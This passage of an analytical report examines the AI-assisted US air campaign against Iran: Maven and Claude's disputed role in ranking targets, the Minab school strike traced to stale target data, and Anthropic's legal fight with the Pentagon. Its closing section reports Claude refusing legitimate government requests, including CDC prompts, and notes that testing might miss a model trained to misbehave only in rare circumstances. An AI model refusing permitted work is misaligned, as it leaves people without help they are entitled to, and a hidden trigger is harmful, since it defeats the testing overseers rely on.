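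Other well-informed sources add little independent evidence. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Probasco's study, wrote in July that "media reports" indicated Maven was a key enabler of the campaign's tempo. CSIS called the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gave no earlier count for comparison. That factor of ten matches the NGA official's estimate for computer vision and may repeat it. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reported that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said people would look back on the campaign as the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI. Sankar is in a position to know, but his company sells Maven.

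The number of strikes depended on more than software. Cooper said that more than 50,000 troops, 200 fighter aircraft and two aircraft carriers were taking part, and called it the largest American build-up in the region in a generation. US aircraft had made more than 8,000 combat flights by 21 March. A force of that size would have hit many targets even with the older tools, and no public evidence shows how many fewer it would have hit.

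Usage figures give a rough idea of how much staff relied on the language model. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose by 89 percent from one month to the next. Peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, rose by 4,425 percent, to roughly 45 times the earlier level, and at one point reached about 20 billion a day. Divided among the 50,000 users Stanley reported in May, 20 billion tokens is 400,000 each, more than Breaking Defense's figure for a civilian power user who writes code with AI all day. Since most account holders do not log in daily, most of the tokens probably came from software feeding documents through the model automatically rather than from officers typing questions. The figures cover all of Maven's uses, not only targeting, and supplying a war with fuel and spare parts also generates many documents.

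### Two accounts of what Claude did

According to the Post's report, as quoted on the links page skybrian-links, during planning before the war "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave precise coordinates for them and ranked them by importance. The Post attributed this to two people, one of whom said that pairing Maven with Claude had turned weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations. The Post also reported that the AI tools evaluate strikes afterwards.

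Defense One's account, in which Claude coordinates Maven's other modules and does not itself recommend targets, seems to contradict this.

The Post relies on people who apparently knew the system at first hand, but readers cannot check who they were or what they saw. It also attributes the suggestions to Maven and Claude together, which leaves open which part of the system made them. Defense One points out that much of Maven is older than language models. This shows that Maven could work without Claude, but not what Claude was doing in February 2026, after more than a year of integration. Defense One bases the claim that Claude makes no recommendations on Joshi, a journalist who was also reporting what others said, so it hedges by writing that Claude "appears to be" an add-on.

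Other accounts fall between these two or are closer to the Post's. The Wall Street Journal reported that CENTCOM used Claude for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and simulating battle scenarios (Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Responsible Statecraft noted that Bloomberg's sources called Claude central to Maven. Klare writes, without citing a source, that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, rank them by strategic importance and draw up a new list once damage reports arrive. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an international relations scholar and former Navy intelligence officer says instead that Maven's algorithms identify potential targets from satellite and other data, and Claude helps planners sort the information and decide on targets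 and priorities.

That division would make both accounts largely true. For example, a planner might ask for the coastal missile batteries that most threaten shipping. Claude would turn the question into a search of Maven's database, which might return 140 sites with coordinates that analysts and computer-vision models had entered earlier. Claude would then read the reports attached to each site and rank the sites. Someone watching the screen would say that Maven, powered by Claude, had suggested and ranked 140 targets, while an engineer might say that Claude had found nothing and had only connected the planner to the database.

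The ranking remains in dispute. If Claude determines which sites come first, and planners have time or bombs for only the first fifty, then in practice it is recommending targets, whatever the module is called. If a separate scoring program sets the order and Claude only reports it, Defense One is right. The accounts would directly contradict each other only if Claude had proposed a site that no analyst or other model had already flagged, and none of the reporting describes such a case. Records of planners' queries and the model's outputs could settle the matter, but they are classified.

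Retellings have overstated the Post's claim. The Post reported hundreds of suggestions during planning and, separately, 1,000 targets struck. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* lists among its key points that Claude helped generate around 1,000 prioritised targets on the first day, and NDTV reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options that day. If "hundreds" covers everything the system suggested before the war, some of the first day's targets must have come from elsewhere. The Decoder also cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system recommends weapons based on stockpiles and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. This claim deserves more attention than it has had, because reviewing a ready-made legal argument is a different job for a lawyer than starting with the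 evidence.

### The claim that Grok helped

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued Elon Musk's AI company xAI over gas turbines that power its data centres near the border of Tennessee and Mississippi. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI's model for government use, Grok Gov, was vital to national security (Kanu, 2026, *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*). Stanley supplied a sworn statement in support.

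According to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, Stanley wrote that Grok Gov was already operating within Project Maven. Stanley credited the Maven Smart System with having "enabled" American strikes on 2,000 separate targets, with slightly more than 2,000 munitions, in one 96-hour period of Epic Fury. Stanley also wrote that Grok Gov made possible "greatly increased operational efficiency." Common Dreams and a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre took the sentence about the strikes to mean that Grok itself had enabled them. The excerpted report attributed the claim to the Justice Department.

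Stanley named the operation but did not give the dates. They are very probably 28 February to 4 March, the first four days, because Cooper gave nearly the same numbers at the time: almost 2,000 targets and more than 2,000 munitions in less than 100 hours. The match is not quite conclusive, because US forces averaged about 500 targets a day in the following week, which also makes 2,000 in 96 hours.

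If the dates are right, it is doubtful that Grok helped with those strikes. CSIS wrote on 2 June that Anthropic had powered Maven's language-model functions "to date", and that it was unclear which other companies' models would join. It quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily have switched on other models. The Post's sources in March also named Claude and said that the military would keep using it while waiting for a replacement. Stanley did not mention Grok in written testimony to Congress in May about what had made the 13,000 strikes possible.

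The sworn statement probably combines two separate facts, that Maven supported 2,000 strikes in four days and that Grok was running inside Maven by June. The filing was meant to show that Grok was indispensable, and the two facts read as one claim when placed together. Grok may also already have been doing some smaller job on classified networks in February. The Decoder reports that Stanley described Grok as one of just four models supporting critical operations on those networks, and it connects this to the strikes on Iran. In the statement, Stanley put Grok's volume in Maven at nearly two billion tokens a day, about a tenth of the wartime peak. The dates and measures may differ, but even on that figure Grok would not have handled most of the volume at the peak.

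### Whether the speed helped

The military argument for speed is that launchers that fire and then move have to be found and hit before they move. A defender will also find it hard to organise a response if it is losing radars and command posts faster than staff can reroute orders. Cooper said in March that AI let American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and one of the Post's sources said that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to counterstrike. On 5 March Cooper reported that Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent since the war began and drone attacks by 83 percent, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Fire Down 90 Percent*.

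The clearest single benefit of AI is in getting threat warnings to pilots faster, which is separate from choosing targets. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. A gain on that scale would save aircraft and crews, because a warning half an hour old is of little use to a pilot.

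The fall in missile fire is weaker evidence of AI's effect. Iran had lost its Supreme Leader and many senior officials on the first day, Israel was also bombing it, and a government expecting a long war has reason to save its missiles. All of these would have reduced the rate of fire even if the Americans had planned everything on paper. The drop is what one would expect if faster targeting mattered, but it doesn't show how much it mattered.

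By the spring the results looked less decisive. President Trump said in late March that about 90 percent of Iran's missiles and launchers were gone, but by mid-May he put the figure for missiles at 82 percent, PBS News reported. Cooper told lawmakers in May that Iran kept a "very moderate if not small" capability to continue its strikes. He testified that the campaign's three objectives were to wreck Iran's missile, drone and naval forces, and that it had significantly degraded all three forces, Medill News Service reported. Cooper did not list the nuclear programme, which Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had repeatedly named as a reason for the war. In under forty days the campaign largely achieved the objectives Cooper listed, but not those Trump had given.

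Feldstein argues that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not bear them out. In this view, targeting systems maximise the number of valuable targets available to strike but do not address whether striking more of them will achieve anything. Joshi, writing in Defense One, similarly sees "operational excellence" without a "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the aims of the war. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that strategic air power has failed yet again, even with the help of AI. O'Connor reported that by late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

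None of this contradicts Cooper's statement in March, which was about making decisions quickly. Maven may have made the bombing more efficient even if bombing could not deliver what the president wanted. It is less clear whether the software contributed to the failure, perhaps because a long list of targets makes an air campaign look more promising than it is. Trump's remarks offer some support for that. On 11 March he told Axios (2026) that the war would end soon because there was "practically nothing left to target", which suggests he equated running out of targets with winning. US forces then struck some 7,500 more targets in the following four weeks. But presidents were counting targets long before Maven, and no one has shown that the system's speed changed a decision to start or continue the war.

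O'Connor also cites a July message from Cooper that the list of designated targets in Iran had been "mostly exhausted". According to the original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), Cooper was referring only to a two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz. He advised that it had reached the limit of its effectiveness after significantly degrading Iran's ability to attack ships. Cooper said that a possible next step was to return to major combat and finish the 20 percent of Epic Fury's designated targets that US forces had never struck. If the 13,000 were the other 80 percent, the full list had about 16,000 entries.

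A surplus of some 3,000 targets suggests that by April the supply of targets no longer limited the campaign, and that producing them faster would have added little. By the summer, other shortages mattered more. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned in private that a lack of air-defence interceptors could make it hard to protect American forces and allies. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July, partly on Cooper's advice. Feldstein's criticism therefore fits Trump better than it fits Cooper, who had praised the speed of the tools in March and four months later recommended stopping the bombing around the strait.

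## The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile that was almost certainly American hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the building had once been part of that base. Officials have blamed an outdated record. That can explain how the building got onto a target list, but several people and systems could have removed it.

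### The morning of 28 February

The bombing of Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). A Minab resident told the group that school staff started calling parents at around 10:00, asking them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45. But Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two sons died there, said in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit. A satellite image from around 10:30 shows no damage, and videos of the smoke were circulating by noon, so the strike must have happened between those times.

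Accounts also differ on how quickly the missiles followed one another. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes three strikes, with enough time after the first for the principal to move pupils into a prayer room and phone their parents before the second hit that room. Karyanipak heard two more blasts within five or ten seconds of the first. Someone in the American chain of command would have had a chance to stop the later missiles if the gap was several minutes, but not if it was seconds. Karyanipak's account should be treated with caution because a media organisation with government ties was present, but a witness trying to please Iran's government would have had more reason to lengthen the gap than to shorten it. The US Navy's launch and impact times would show how long the gap was.

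The missiles probably hit their intended targets. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The school was therefore one of several buildings hit in an attack on the whole compound. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school building was itself an approved target, which would mean the mistake was made before the missiles were fired.

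Eight munitions experts identified a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US warships fire, in a video of a strike on a building near the school. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk strike next to the school. Iranian state television showed fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, though TIME (2026) could not verify where they came from. The United States is the only party to the war known to have the missile. Since the video shows a hit on a neighbouring building, the best evidence about the school itself is the US military's preliminary finding of American responsibility, which The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to KTNV.

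Counts of the dead vary. New Lines Magazine reported the earliest counts, which came from the Red Crescent. The Washington Post and a CNN report by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, gave figures from Iranian state media. Livingstone (2026) cited UN and Iranian officials in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The two latest counts are from Airwars (2026) and O'Connor's analysis in Newsweek.

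| Date in 2026 | Origin of the figure | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Red Crescent | at least 108 |
| 1 March | Red Crescent | 153 |
| 11 March | Iranian state media, in The Washington Post | at least 175 |
| March | Iranian state media, in Cohen and colleagues | at least 168 children and 14 teachers |
| 24 March | UN and Iranian officials, in Livingstone | at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
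| 8 October | Airwars | at least 157 |
| Late November | O'Connor | 156, including 120 children |

The number 168 appears once as the total death toll and once as the number of children killed, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The autumn figures are lower than those from 11 March onward and close to the Red Crescent's 153. They are probably more accurate, since there had been months to check who had died. O'Connor's figures imply 36 adult deaths, which also fits the accounts of parents arriving to collect their children better than the figure of 14 teachers does. Airwars also counts at least 95 wounded.

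### How the school stayed in the records

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the base. By 2016, a wall separated the school from the base. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and reports that separate entrances followed by early 2016. According to Just Security, workers also took down the watchtowers, marked out a playing field on the paved yard and painted the walls pink and blue. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. A medical clinic in the same compound was walled off between 2022 and 2023, according to Brumfiel (2026).

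The school's website had been online for years. The school could also be found by scanning Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It may still have had links to the IRGC's navy, but experts have said that being beside a base, or even inside one, does not make a school a legitimate target.

The United States did not update its record to reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of possible targets, in which each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA. If each thought the other was responsible, that alone could explain why neither updated the entry for years.

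An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

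The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, roughly three years after the new wall and entrances were added. If the figure is right, even the old pictures showed a separate site with a playground, so their age cannot fully explain the strike. A reviewer given the label "naval facility" and no earlier image to compare may have seen what the label led them to expect.

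It is also unclear what label the building had in the record. One of the Washington Post's sources said that officials had identified it as a factory, another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, and Just Security says that the DIA had coded it as part of the base. A factory label would mean that an analyst had assessed this particular building and got it wrong, whereas a base label could mean that planners had relied on an old boundary without checking what was inside it.

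Stale data is a known danger in targeting because a record can be wrong for years and cause no harm until someone uses it. US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly relying on an outdated map. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Even if only one in a thousand military buildings passed to civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 would contain about ten such buildings after ten years without updates.

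Just Security places the likely failure in target development, the second of six phases in US targeting doctrine. In this phase, officers must confirm that a nominated target is currently lawful and must review all the available intelligence instead of relying on a label assigned earlier. Later checks were less likely to catch the error. A lawyer working from the DIA's label would have taken the building for a military one, and the no-strike list presumably omitted a building that everyone thought was part of a base.

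Albergotti's sources described another check, in which reviewers would have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would have asked for computer vision to compare older and newer images. But for a site like this, they would have needed that comparison to notice the anomaly. The Los Angeles Times described a further accuracy check, called target vetting, as optional. A former senior intelligence official told the paper that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out.

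### Stale data, people, time or software

Four explanations have circulated: outdated data, a failed human check, too little time for checking, and an error by AI. More than one may be true. Almost all the evidence that could confirm them is in government hands.

| Explanation | Who holds the evidence | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The DIA and CENTCOM | The entry as it stood on 27 February, with the date of every edit |
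| Failed human check | CENTCOM and the investigating officer | A log showing who received a warning about this entry and who overrode it |
| Too little time | CENTCOM's planners | Deadlines, the backlog of unchecked entries, and any refused requests for more time or analysts |
| Error by AI | The Pentagon and perhaps Palantir | Maven's logs, showing whether software nominated the building, produced its coordinates or left out a warning |

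There is strong evidence that the targeting data was out of date. Within two weeks of the strike, officials and people briefed on the first findings had given similar accounts to several news organisations. Cohen and colleagues reported that CENTCOM created the coordinates using outdated information. These outlets may have shared some sources, but the satellite images independently show that a military label was wrong.

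In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence, which added to the evidence that a human check had failed. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

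The reports do not establish whether an alert was attached to the school's own entry or commanders set aside a general warning about thousands of entries. Setting aside a general warning may be worse than dismissing a doubt about one building, because commanders would have accepted that an unknown number of targets would be wrong, and the same decision would cover every other outdated entry on the list. Either way, an alert that a record is old does not show that the building is a school. Just Security judged that a case against commanders under international criminal law would be unlikely to succeed without evidence of a specific warning about the misclassification. It thought a more realistic charge would be dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law that doesn't require intent.

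Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the Minab strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Those cases show that the military could make such mistakes before it had a language model in Maven, but Maven may still have played a part in this one.

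The argument that staff had too little time is weaker than it first appears, because the target was a fixed building on a list prepared before the war and had been a school for about ten years. A person familiar with the process did tell the Washington Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at CENTCOM, and three others said that older targets may not have had updated vetting. Defense One concluded that targets were being acquired faster than they could be verified. But if comparing one entry with a recent image and a public map takes five minutes, checking the first day's thousand targets would take about 83 hours, or one long day for ten analysts. The US government chose when to start the war, so it could have allowed time for this check.

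But there may have been too few qualified people to do the work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely fill its posts. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. An understaffed team would struggle more as a campaign went on and new targets arrived daily, so a shortage of time is probably a better explanation for the later weeks of the war than for its first morning.

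"Error by AI" could mean that software wrongly identified the school as military, repeated a person's earlier mistake, or failed to catch that mistake. No public evidence supports the first possibility. The site's military label predates the war by years, and a former senior defense official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. Just Security notes that officials have also called an error by an AI-assisted targeting system unlikely.

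The second is quite plausible. DIA databases feed Maven, so the software could have suggested and ranked an outdated entry, making it look like a fresh recommendation. Just Security wrote that the software "may have laundered" the error into the strike package. A ranked entry on a modern screen probably looks more trustworthy than a line in a database from the 1980s. This mattered only if the Minab entry passed through Maven's recommendations, and nobody has said publicly that it did.

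In the third sense the software did fail, along with everyone else. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have exposed it. The military had the means to make such checks, including language models, computer vision and years of satellite images, but apparently nobody had set them to recheck old entries. According to Albergotti, the military's AI is designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine fixed ones that analysts have already identified.

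Palantir and Anthropic, whose software was in Maven, have added little information about the strike. Both declined to comment in March. Palantir has since said that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be true, but the logs that would contain such evidence are not public, and Palantir has an interest in denying fault. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If Anthropic cannot find out how the military used its own model on a given day, outsiders will have to rely on the Pentagon's inquiry.

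### Lewis's case for different tools

Larry Lewis, a researcher who studies civilian harm in military operations, argues that AI copying existing practice will repeat the unchallenged assumptions behind it faster. At Minab, the assumption was that a database label remained correct unless somebody objected. Software built to imitate staff who rely on such labels will rely on them too, and will process many more each day. Requiring a person to approve each target would not solve this, because that person would be making the same assumption.

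Lewis proposes that militaries ask for tools designed to prevent civilian harm. Some targeting experts have suggested one that automatically compares target entries with public services like Google Maps, The Decoder reports. The software would look up each entry's coordinates on the public map and send any mismatch to a person. It could also compare the newest satellite image with the one on file and flag new walls, gates or playgrounds. Either test would probably have flagged the school in Minab. The tool would also have to write its findings into the target database, or they might never get there, like the analyst's note from 2019.

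The bypassed alerts are the main difficulty for this proposal. If CNN's sources are right, the staff already had software that alerted them to recheck old intelligence, and commanders went ahead anyway. A new tool would have to do more than display a warning. For instance, it could lock the target until a named officer had looked at a current image and signed for it. This would slow a campaign down, particularly if the tool raised many false alarms, and an enemy could exploit it by marking bases as schools on public maps. A flag should therefore only trigger a check. These drawbacks look acceptable for fixed targets on a list prepared in advance, where a day's delay rarely matters, but would be much harder to accept for a missile launcher about to drive away.

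### The unpublished investigation

The military had evidence almost immediately that it had probably hit the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Battle damage assessment has three stages. The first two, which cover whether a strike hit and damaged its target, pointed to American responsibility within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this review as of early July, according to Cohen.

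Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They linked it to the DIA's assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, which undermined Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's capabilities and angered the White House. A US official said instead that an independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, but one of the sources said both could have been done at the same time. The official's explanation is less convincing because the inquiry has produced no public result.

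That inquiry began in March. Michigan Public (2026) reported that it was expected to take months and to include interviews with everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside CENTCOM led it and submitted a report in April, which CENTCOM was still holding in July. The US official said the command needed to look further because the failures went back years. Meanwhile, CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews, although they might have helped commanders still bombing Iran avoid the same mistake. As of June, according to Airwars, the US had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base.

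In March more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the use of AI in the war and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. In June senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its investigation, according to the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). On 13 July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand called on the administration to disclose the findings within a week, according to Reuters' *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded* (2026). Trump told Fox News that week, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

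International bodies want someone other than the US military to investigate. On 12 March, eight UN experts called for independent investigations of attacks that might be grave violations of the law of war, citing the school, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has also asked for an independent inquiry. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the group has called for a war crimes investigation.

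According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg story, Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon still had not released its findings by 26 November.

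## The replacement of Claude inside Maven

The day before the Minab strike, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, so the strike played no part in the decision. The dispute was over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI model. Anthropic won in one court and lost in another, and meanwhile the Pentagon moved Maven to other companies' models.

### How Claude entered Maven

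The military began using Claude in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude entered Maven through Palantir late that year. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

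On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with Claude's help, though what Claude did in the raid remains unclear. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic later raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation had raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software.

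Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Lin found nothing in the record on whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else, and no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it. The question might still worry an officer planning another raid, but one question to a business partner is weak evidence that a company would disable its product.

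### What each side wanted

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general-purpose AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

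Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each ban. He objected to autonomous weapons on practical grounds, saying that today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not meet this objection, because he thought the law had not caught up with AI.

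The government's main reason was control over how it could use the models. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later he wrote that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

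As a more concrete example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander would not want to depend on a phone call to a software company during a battle. But Lin noted that this arrangement came from an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

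Neither ban seems to have prevented anything Maven was doing. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without any human involvement, whereas officers using Maven approve targets before a strike. He also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the bans had not slowed the military's use of Claude. The disagreement was probably more about future uses and who should decide on them. It could have affected Maven later, for example if officers had begun approving long lists of targets so quickly that their approval meant little.

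### The order and the phase-out

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. The bombing of Iran began about nine and a half hours after Trump's post, with Claude still in Maven. Its continued use was consistent with the order, because Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. Amodei had already offered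 to keep the models available during a transition.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the designation letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But Hegseth's post had told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

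### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, which led to cases in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
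| Ruling | Set aside the designation, 27 August | Upheld the designation 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote while he was negotiating the contract. The memo called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, but two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

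The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under the broader law and on 8 April declined to suspend it. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the reasoning quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

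The courts disagreed about the government's motive. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. The timing partly supports this, since Hegseth made the threat two days before Amodei's public statement and tied it to that term. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, and the refusal doesn't explain why Hegseth told contractors to end even unrelated business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed that order.

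On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Is a supplier's influence a security risk?

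The majority reasoned that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product in a way that denies or disrupts its use. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, so the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would do what it needed. In the majority's view, Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

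Anthropic replied that it has no back door or "kill switch". According to evidence it gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. This evidence is a strong answer to the fear of a shutdown during an operation. On 17 March Michael told the court that such interference was reasonably likely, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually said that real-time access was not its "true concern".

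The appeals majority also relied on updates, holding that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic would train. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic's case on this point rests on that testing. Lin noted that the Pentagon did not explain in its record why the testing would be inadequate. Testing should catch a model that refuses ordinary targeting questions, but it could miss one trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances.

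One of the refusals behind the majority's argument occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. This case is less worrying than it sounds because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, it shows that a model can refuse legitimate requests without anyone intending it to.

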